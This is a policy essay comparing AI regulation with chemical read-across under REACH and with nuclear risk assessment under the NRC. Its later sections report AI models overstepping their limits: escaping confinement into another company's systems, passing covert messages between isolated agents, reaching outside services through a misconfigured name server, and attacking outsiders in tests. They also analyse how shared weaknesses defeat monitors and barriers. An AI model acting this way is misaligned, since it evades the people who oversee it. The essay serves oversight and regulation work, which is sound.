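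### How often companies use read-across, and how often it fails

Between 2008 and July 2025, companies used read-across in 24.4 per cent of cases and experiments in 31.9 per cent, according to CIRS's *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* (2026). About half of those experiments predated REACH. Companies relied most on read-across for the complex effects that matter most to health, including cancer and reproductive harm.

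ECHA often rejects read-across. It accepted 49 per cent of 304 read-across arguments in the testing proposals it had ruled on by August 2023. Arguments based on a group of substances succeeded more often than those based on a single one. Many arguments fail for mundane reasons. EFSA (2025) lists poor documentation, vague identification of the substances and low-quality source studies, along with weak reasons for expecting the same effect.

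Two substances can also be similar enough for one purpose but not for another. In its review of ECHA's decisions, *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball et al., 2016) describes a company that proposed to test one chemical and apply the results to another. ECHA accepted this for the 90-day study in mammals but not for a study in earthworms.

ECHA examines only a minority of dossiers closely, and the rejection rate covers only the arguments it examined. In 2016 it made 183 compliance checks and asked for more information in 168 of them, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). ECHA targeted its checks, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower. From 2021 to 2025 it evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 missing items, according to CIRS's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026). One decision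 can cover several companies' dossiers, so these figures don't give a failure rate. By the end of that period, ECHA's checks had covered 34.5 per cent of the substances above 100 tonnes.

REACH's "no data, no market" rule has been more reliable at making companies submit a dossier than at ensuring that the data in it are good. An AI law that copied the rule would need enough inspectors to read what companies submitted.

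### From tonnes to training compute

AI laws also have tiers, mostly based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The threshold in California's law on frontier models is 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb for estimating the training compute of an ordinary language model is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU threshold.

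Compute, like tonnage, is easy to count, and a developer knows it before release. But tonnage is a proxy for exposure and doesn't indicate how toxic a substance is, while compute is a proxy for capability, which is closer to hazard, and doesn't indicate how many people will use the model. The AI Act's compute threshold therefore depends on how a model is made rather than how widely it is used.

Compute thresholds also become outdated in a way that tonnage bands don't, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, while a tonne of a given chemical is as toxic now as it was in 2007. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* gives the example of distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. New York's law, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from ones above its threshold, but California's did not, though the state must review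 its definition by January 2027. The EU has more room to adjust, because the Commission can cover a model below the threshold and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

New designs can reduce the computation needed for training even more. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard ones after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the rule of thumb above, a model of the same size would need less than a sixth of the operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in little more than two years.

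Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that such gains would weaken laws based on the size of the training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also think regulators will struggle to decide which operations count as training, for example when a run crashes and restarts or when one model writes practice problems for another.

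Compute is still a useful and easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, as long as someone keeps adjusting the threshold and nobody treats a model below it as safe.

### Counting users, or picking companies

For AI models, the real counterpart of tonnage is the number of users. The AI Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how regulators might count individual users as well as businesses. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it represents only its authors' opinion.

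Each month, any company that gives people access to a model would report how many users had sent the model more than a set number of requests. It would count registered accounts where possible and internet addresses otherwise. Regulators would add up the figures for each model across all companies, so ten firms offering the same model could not each stay under the limit, the way ten importers of a chemical can under REACH. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies with a few thousand users would have to report, and that a model's reach would start to count towards systemic risk once its users numbered in the millions.

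Their main concern is bias. A slight political slant makes little difference in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. They accept that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. An engineered pandemic might need only one user, so a user count would be a poor guide to that risk. In a 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google made a similar objection and added that nobody knows the number of users until after release. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to car crash tests.

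Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the rules on the company. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of powerful models, and small firms would be exempt. The rules could also address dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as the theft of a training method or dozens of small models working together.

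They also argue against triggers based on dangerous properties themselves, because a law that applied only to models with a known dangerous tendency would give developers a reason not to look for one. Europe had this problem with old chemicals before REACH.

However, falling costs would weaken a spending threshold. If matching today's best models becomes ten times cheaper, a company could do it for $100 million and stay outside the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that they aim to catch new dangers where they first appear, at the frontier. That is reasonable for gathering evidence, but a model that could help someone make a weapon would be just as dangerous if it were cheap to build.

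REACH offers a partial answer, because signs of hazard can oblige a company to test earlier than its tonnage band requires. An AI law could likewise require basic data from every large developer, and more data as the number of users grows. It could require the most demanding tests for any model that scores high on a quick test of dangerous capability, however few people use it.

### Reading across from one AI model to another

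Developers release new versions of their models every few months, and full testing is slow, so they have a strong reason to rely on results from earlier versions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows a form of this. Signatories normally have to bring in outside evaluators, but they may skip this step for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable.

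The code sets conditions much like ECHA's. The signatory must know the reference model well and foresee no materially different way for the new model to do harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, allowing for negligible error. It must also have no known difference from the reference model that could be expected to raise the risk, including differences in architecture, safeguards and propensities (how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do).

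The strict benchmark condition stops a developer from using the code to read across to a more capable successor. The last condition is weaker because it depends on what the developer knows. A company that runs only capability benchmarks may never discover that the new model behaves differently.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests show how much related models can differ. In its simulated exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. Reading across from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would have made the newer model look far more dangerous than it was. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did, reading across could have led to the worse mistake of making a new model look too safe. If Astra also scored higher on the relevant benchmarks, the code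 would not have let OpenAI rely on the older models' results.

Developers can't always explain such behaviour. When Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the bias behind its models' attacks on real systems, it found no single cause. A toxicologist who didn't know why one substance was toxic would have trouble arguing that a similar one wasn't.

A model can also meet the benchmark condition and still behave worse than its reference. Anthropic tested models on programming jobs that they could not finish inside their restricted environment. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to probe or break out of the environment more often than Mythos 5 (70 against 59 per cent). Sonnet 4.6 probably scores below Mythos 5 on capability tests, and if so it would meet the condition with Mythos 5 as the reference. Anthropic knows about the difference in behaviour from its own test, so the last condition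 should rule the claim out, but an outsider who knew only the maker and the benchmark scores would have no reason to object.

### What evidence of similarity would be enough

A good read-across argument for AI would start, like ECHA's, by identifying exactly what it compares. The developer would specify the version of both models, how it trained them, and what tools and instructions they came with. Regulators disagreed about glyphosate partly because some tests used the pure chemical and others used Roundup, and a chatbot and an agent built on the same model may differ at least as much as those two substances.

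The developer would then explain why the difference between the two models shouldn't matter for the risk in question. If the new version is the old one with its numbers stored less precisely to save memory, the developer can reasonably expect similar behaviour, though someone should still check. The case for expecting similar conduct is much weaker after another round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so can also reward cheating.

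The argument would also have to be specific to one effect. If a larger model trained on the same text lacked some piece of virology knowledge, it may be reasonable to infer that a smaller model lacks it too, much as ECHA accepts predictions based on the worst case. But the same inference doesn't work for conduct, as the comparison of Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos 5 suggests.

Finally, the developer would give both models the same short set of tests, chosen to reveal the effect directly. Such testing is much easier for AI than for chemicals because it needs computing time rather than animals. Testers would need about 650 independent runs of each model to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 10 to 16 per cent of runs.

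Such a comparison, though, does very little to reduce the testing needed for rare behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, showing that a new model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, however well the old model did. Read-across would save the most where testing is expensive, as in a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices grow a virus.

As with chemicals, evidence from a series of models would be stronger than evidence from one predecessor. If ten versions with varied training all behaved alike, an eleventh whose training fell in the middle of that range probably would too. But regulators usually worry most about the newest and most capable model, which lies beyond the end of the series.

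## Judging accidents never observed: the NRC's adequate-protection standard

Reading across works only when a similar product already has a record, and in the 1950s nuclear power stations had none. A few small experimental reactors had damaged their fuel, but no commercial plant had melted down when the US government had to decide whether to license the first ones. It could have measured how often such plants melt down only by letting companies build many of them and waiting.

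The best argument for relying on engineering analysis is that even an unprecedented meltdown would have familiar causes. Pumps fail, valves stick, storms bring down power lines and operators misread gauges, all often enough for engineers to count. Physicists can calculate how much heat the fuel keeps producing after a shutdown and how long the cooling water would take to boil away. Engineers can use these facts to estimate how often a plant would melt down and work out which part to improve first, without having to learn the same things from accidents that hurt people.

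### How safe, and how sure

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator may let a reactor run only if it finds that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The regulator was originally the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since 1975. Congress did not define "adequate", which describes how safe a reactor must be. The regulations set the standard of proof, or how sure the agency must be that a reactor is that safe, at "reasonable assurance". In 1976 an appeals court refused to interpret this as requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

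In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how sure the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) must be that a reactor is safe, and when. A company wanted to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor cooled by liquid sodium, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) that the AEC's own safety advisers thought there was too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC still granted a construction permit in 1956, finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run there without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had positively established that such a plant could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. Three unions challenged the permit, arguing that the AEC had to make a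 firm finding of safety before construction.

The Court held that the firm finding could wait until the company asked to operate the plant, because reactor design was changing fast and builders might solve some of the problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider the money already spent when it decided on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the plant would have to raise its power in steps, with a public hearing at each one. Justice Douglas, dissenting, doubted that officials would disregard the money. He wrote that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" and that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side.

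The AEC did license Fermi 1. In 1966 a metal plate that builders had added late as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked some of the sodium coolant, and 2 of the 103 fuel assemblies melted. The advisers had been right that nobody understood the design well enough, but the outer barriers held and no radiation escaped.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit decided when the NRC may consider cost. The case concerned a 1985 rule on backfitting, the NRC's term for ordering the owners of existing reactors to add safety equipment. Under the rule, the NRC would generally order a backfit only if the added safety was substantial and justified the cost. The court read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it enforces that level. It may also order improvements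 beyond that level, and there it may weigh cost as strictly as it likes. The court struck down the rule because the NRC intended to consider cost whenever it redefined adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to rule this out, and the same court upheld the new version, according to the law reporter ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The NRC still has discretion, because the judges accepted that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk and left the NRC to decide how much risk is acceptable. Commissioners who think a measure costs too much can't give that as their reason for rejecting it, but they can conclude that plants are adequately safe without it.

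### Why a clean record proves little

The 3/*n* rule of thumb assumes that meltdowns happen at random, at a steady rate of *r* per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*.

Showing from experience alone that a type of reactor melts down less than once in 10,000 years would therefore take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The 94 or so reactors in the United States would need about 320 years to accumulate that many. If one meltdown happened in that time, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 reactor-years. This calculation assumes that the reactors are alike, so experience with existing reactors would not count toward a new design.

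By early 1979, large water-cooled reactors in the United States had run for about 400 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record was compatible with a meltdown rate as high as one per 130 reactor-years, or one every two years among the 70 or so plants then operating. A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted down that March.

### Barriers and design-basis accidents

The engineers' first answer was defence in depth, which means putting several barriers between the fuel and the public so that one failure can't cause a disaster. Fermi 1 had two control rods to adjust its power. Eight more hung from an electromagnet and would drop in to stop the reaction if it ran too fast. Thick layers of concrete, graphite and steel surrounded the reactor underground, and the building on top could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT. No expert who testified thought a larger explosion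 was at all likely.

Engineers would now call that explosion a design-basis accident, an accident chosen in advance that the plant must be able to survive. For water-cooled reactors, the classic example is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The designer has to show that the emergency cooling would still work under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, even if one safety component also failed.

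Inspectors can check such a calculation, and a plant either passes or doesn't. But the method gives no estimate of how likely the accident is, and it doesn't cover accidents that aren't on the list. A plant could survive the largest pipe break and still melt down after a small leak that its operators misunderstood.

### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each of many possible accidents would happen. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as a generator that won't start, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

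Take a plant that needs power from the grid to run its cooling pumps, and suppose it loses that power once in 25 years. Two diesel generators should then start. Each fails one time in 50, so if the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam can then cool the core for some hours, but it fails one time in ten. If it works, the crew must restore power before the batteries run out, and one time in four they don't manage it. (The figures are invented, but they aren't absurd.)

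| Generators | Steam pump | Power back in time? | Core | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | Once in 25 years |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | Once in 93,000 years |
| Both fail | Works | No | Damaged | Once in 280,000 years |
| Both fail | Fails | Too late | Damaged | Once in 625,000 years |

The last two rows add up to core damage about once in 190,000 years. Engineers can't measure that rate directly, but they can measure everything that went into it. For example, a few thousand test starts are enough to show how often a generator fails. A full assessment adds up many such accident sequences, including those that involve fires, earthquakes and broken pipes.

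The total depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance error, core damage becomes more than three times as frequent. If a flood knocks out the grid connection and both generators once in 1,000 years, such floods alone would damage the core about once in 3,100 years, which is about 60 times as often as everything in the table combined.

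### The 1986 safety goals

For three decades the regulators licensed reactors without putting a number on acceptable risk. In 1986 the NRC set numerical goals for the risk to people who live near a plant. As NRC staff summarise the goals, an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals come to a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

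Tracing radiation from a damaged core to the people it might kill is laborious, so the NRC later adopted a simpler benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. If all 94 American reactors barely met it, the country would have a damaged core about once a century. The goals are policy, not regulation, but they have influenced later decisions, especially about which backfits are worth their cost.

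### How the estimates have fared

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Rasmussen's team examined two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In the executive summary, they described reactor accidents as less likely and less serious than fires, plane crashes and natural disasters.

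In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that the method was sound and that the agency should use it more. But the group thought the team had greatly understated how uncertain its numbers were, and could not tell whether the numbers were too high or too low. One difficulty was failures with a common cause, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables and disabled several safety systems at once. The NRC withdrew its approval of the executive summary in January 1979.

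Two months later a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, whereas Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors. According to later analysis cited by Longstreth and colleagues, the team had identified this kind of accident and expected its effects on health to be slight. The team's estimate of frequency is harder to judge. If a core melted once in 20,000 reactor-years on average, as the team estimated, the chance of a meltdown in the first 400 was only 2 per cent, so either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low.

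The NRC responded by stationing two inspectors at every plant and setting up an office to collect data on how plants were running. The data improved later risk assessments because analysts no longer had to borrow so many failure rates from other industries.

In 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which was designed for less than 6 metres. Only one of the 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's risk assessments had concentrated on failures inside the plant. But its owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach nearly 16 metres and had not acted on the result, so better analysis alone would not have helped.

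The NRC then used both tiers of the Act. It ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for such emergencies. Because it classed this equipment as necessary for adequate protection, it did not have to show that the equipment was worth the money. Its staff also recommended filters to catch radioactive material vented from certain reactors, although their figures had not shown that the benefits exceeded the cost. The commissioners declined to require the filters.

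Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than both Rasmussen's estimate and the NRC's benchmark, but it combines very different reactors, and one tsunami accounts for three of the five meltdowns. The record gives no reason to think that analysts can estimate such a rate to within a factor of two, but they weren't wrong by a factor of a thousand either.

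### Part 53 and the fight over conservatism

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to review all its rules and license reactors faster. A year later the NRC counted 27 planned rulemakings, of which it had finished five and published proposals for seven more.

The most important of the finished rules is Part 53, which the NRC (2026) issued in March. The existing rules date from 1956 and were written for water-cooled reactors, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 covers every type of reactor and lets developers justify more of a plant's design and operation by risk analysis. Congress had asked for such a rule in 2019, before the executive order. The problem is that new types of reactor have the least operating experience, so their developers will have to rely on risk analysis where failure rates are least certain.

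In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader package to remove what its chairman, Ho Nieh, called "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Safety requirements would focus on credible scenarios that contribute significantly to the risk, and emergency planning zones would vary with the design. Companies could also begin some site work earlier, so the momentum Justice Douglas described would start building sooner.

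Conservatism here means pessimistic assumptions and extra margin. It costs money, and it can reduce safety if it diverts attention from more likely accidents. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the NRC's stream of new requirements distracted them from running their plants safely. The argument for keeping the margin is that it also protects against whatever the analysts left out. Before the 2011 tsunami, a sea wall at Fukushima high enough for a 14-metre wave would have seemed unnecessarily conservative.

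The NRC also plans to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation, after rejecting petitions to drop it in 2021. The model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, much as the EPA does by default for many carcinogens. Suppose an accident exposed a million people to one millisievert each, about a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year. The model predicts about 50 fatal cancers, while a model with a threshold above that dose predicts none. Epidemiologists couldn't detect 50 extra deaths against the roughly 200,000 cancer deaths expected in that group anyway. If the NRC dropped the model, every reactor would look safer on paper, even though the reactors themselves hadn't changed.

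Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes innovation in energy, want a faster NRC and are open to revisiting the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", but they warn against overcorrection. Too much restructuring could slow the agency down, and a loss of public confidence could set back the industry the reforms are meant to help. They recommend narrow adjustments. They also note that congressional auditors welcomed the NRC's use of probabilistic risk assessment but cautioned against making it the sole or primary basis for decisions.

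### Risk assessment for AI

Like the AEC in 1956, AI regulators can't wait for a record of catastrophes. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define the term. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report no consensus on what the state of the art is. They think nuclear methods fit AI badly without a lot of adaptation. Reactor engineers can mostly list in advance the ways a plant can fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

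Wisakanto and colleagues attempt the adaptation in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Their assessors systematically review a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few well-known scenarios. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the system were good at something or bad at it. They then trace paths from the system to the harm, and from the harm back to the system. They report a broad band of risk with their assumptions written down, rather than a single probability.

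Jackson and colleagues compare two other proposals. In the first, analysts describe specific scenarios and estimate how likely and how harmful each is. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Analysts can revise the network when a capability evaluation or a real incident provides new evidence. The network handles dependence between steps better than multiplying separate probabilities does, but experts still have to estimate the probabilities, and they find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

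### From hazard reports to safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Fermi 1's permit required something similar, a final "hazards summary" showing reasonable assurance that the finished reactor would not endanger the public. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case and inspectors look for flaws in it. Safety cases suit new technology because the company can use any relevant evidence and the regulator doesn't have to think of every test in advance.

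A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review concluded that the people who compiled the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway".

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but accepts that it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

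In November OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is explicitly about defence in depth. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes four barriers. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, confines it to a restricted computing environment, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does. During research the company relies mostly on confinement and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training to prevent harm.

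OpenAI requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Like the arrangement the Supreme Court approved in 1961, this one requires firmer evidence at each stage. Douglas's objection applies here too, because OpenAI has already paid for the training by the last review. OpenAI is also both applicant and regulator, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process.

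Two incidents in 2026 tested the barriers. In July, OpenAI models escaped their confinement during a security exercise and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the exercise, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September, a model in training found a badly configured name server, which looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Confinement had failed, but monitoring caught the model within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

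It still took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically when internet access is detected. The automatic stop probably matters more, since most of the delay in September came after the alarm.

### What AI lacks

Reactor engineers can look up how often a diesel generator fails to start. AI developers have no comparable tables for monitors or restricted environments, and a monitor that catches one model may miss its successor. But AI developers accumulate experience much faster than the nuclear industry does. If ten million agent sessions pass without an escape, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate below about one in 3 million sessions. That holds only if the monitors would have noticed an escape and future sessions resemble past ones. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually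 try to break through the confinement, and it could use the results to estimate failure rates.

AI also has no equivalent of the physics that determines how much heat a shut-down reactor gives off. Part of the difficulty, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that AI systems adapt to new contexts and people have trouble seeing how they work. A developer can instead base its safety case on things that engineers do understand. If it can show that a model has no route to the internet, for example, it doesn't need to predict what the model will attempt there. Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that the most dependable quantitative assurances about advanced AI will have to be provable. It is far easier to prove something about a computer network than about a large model's intentions. But the developer has to find every route first, and OpenAI missed at least two in 2026.

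The lack of independence between barriers seems to me the hardest of these problems to fix.

In July, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal software package service to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The models also reached the internet through this service. One weakness defeated two barriers, much as the tsunami disabled both the generators and their switchgear.

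If four barriers each stop nine escape attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If one attempt in 100 exploits a weakness that all four share, about one in 100 succeeds, so the four barriers protect no better than two independent ones. A model clever enough to hide its reasoning from a monitor may also be good at finding gaps in its confinement. A generator's failures are not timed to do the most damage, whereas a model pursuing a goal may look for the weakest barrier.

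The NRC handles sabotage outside risk assessment. It specifies a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel, and sends mock attackers to test the guards. It doesn't try to estimate how often real attackers will come. AI developers could similarly specify how capable and determined a model their confinement must withstand, and let outsiders supply the attacks used to test it.

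There is no agreement on how much risk from AI is tolerable. Applying the NRC's goal for prompt deaths to AI would mean keeping the chance of an event that killed everyone below 1 in 2 million a year. No existing method could show that an AI system meets that limit, and the goal was meant for people living near a single plant. Some of the work that Jackson and colleagues review instead treats certain risks as intolerable at any probability, an approach modelled on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Advocates of risk assessment can point out that the NRC and its predecessor licensed reactors for 30 years before they had numerical goals. During that time, engineers used the trees mainly to find weak points, and for that they only needed to know which branch was worse.

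## Who should carry the burden of proof, and which error is worse

A regulator who has to decide before all the evidence is in can make the mistake of restricting something harmless or of leaving something harmful alone. With the same evidence, demanding stronger proof before acting makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The right standard of proof therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

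Call the cost of needless regulation *C* and the cost of unregulated harm *H*, and let *p* be the probability that the harm is real. Regulating wastes *C* if the harm isn't real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Regulating is cheaper when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

(*H* includes only the harm that the regulation would prevent, minus what the regulation itself costs.)

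The legal standards of proof fit this formula. In a civil case a mistake is about equally bad whichever side it favours, so *C* equals *H* and the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91 per cent, within the range scholars give for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

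Regulators face a much wider range of costs than juries do. Suppose an agency is considering whether to make a company remove a popular chatbot feature that may worsen some users' delusions. If the feature is harmless, users lose something worth $400 million to them. If it is harmful, leaving it in place costs $100 million. The agency should be at least 80 per cent sure before it acts. Now suppose the agency is considering security checks on models that might help someone start a pandemic. Needless checks would cost $10 billion, and the pandemic they might prevent would cost $10 trillion, so a probability of 0.1 per cent is enough. (All these figures are invented.)

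If nobody can estimate *p*, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. By the formula, the developer should carry it when *H* is much larger than *C*, and the regulator when *C* is much larger. It also matters who can get the evidence most easily. That is usually the maker, which is one reason REACH makes companies supply the data. These two considerations can conflict, as with the chatbot feature, where a mistaken ban would be the worse error but only the company has the usage records. A legislature could then require the regulator to prove harm and the company to hand over the records.

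### What waiting is worth

Regulators can also wait for better evidence. Suppose *C* is $100 million and *H* is $400 million, so the threshold is 20 per cent, and the agency thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the harm is real. A study will settle the question in a year. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, depend on how fast the harm arrives:

| Choice | A tenth of the harm arrives in the first year | All of the harm arrives in the first year |
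|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 70 | 70 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 12 | 120 |
| Never regulate | 120 | 120 |

If the harm builds up slowly, the agency should wait, even though the probability is already above the threshold. The agency should regulate now only if *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *fH*), where *f* is the share of the harm that occurs before the answer arrives. If *f* is one tenth, the threshold rises from 20 to 71 per cent. If the harm is sudden and irreversible, *f* is 1 and the threshold stays at 20 per cent.

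This assumes that the agency can't reverse a needless regulation. If it could lift the regulation after a year, having wasted only a tenth of *C*, the threshold for slow harm would fall back to 20 per cent. So the case for waiting is strongest when the harm is easier to undo than the regulation. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument that uncertainty is a reason to delay building on wild land, because people can still build later but can't restore the land once they have built on it.

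Waiting is also useless unless someone is gathering evidence. Researchers could run informative studies on chatbots and delusions within a few years, and the harm in the meantime, though grave for its victims, would be a small part of the total. For loss of control, there might be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happens.

### The case for waiting

The formula needs a value for *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a usable one for human extinction caused by AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory.

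Forecasters' estimates of AI risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with a record of accurate forecasting. Track records cannot show who is right about rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell which was better.

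This disagreement matters only if the threshold falls between the estimates. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent both medians would justify action, and at 1 per cent only the experts' would. But any one regulation would prevent only some of the catastrophes that forecasters have in mind. If it would prevent one in 20, the estimates fall to 0.15 and 0.019 per cent, and only the experts' would justify action even at the 0.1 per cent threshold.

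Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that those who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates of its risk, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They warn against a version of Pascal's wager in which, if extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability of it, however small, justifies any restriction.

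Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader replied below their essay that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. That is a fair objection to their prediction, though it doesn't establish how likely extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and they favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

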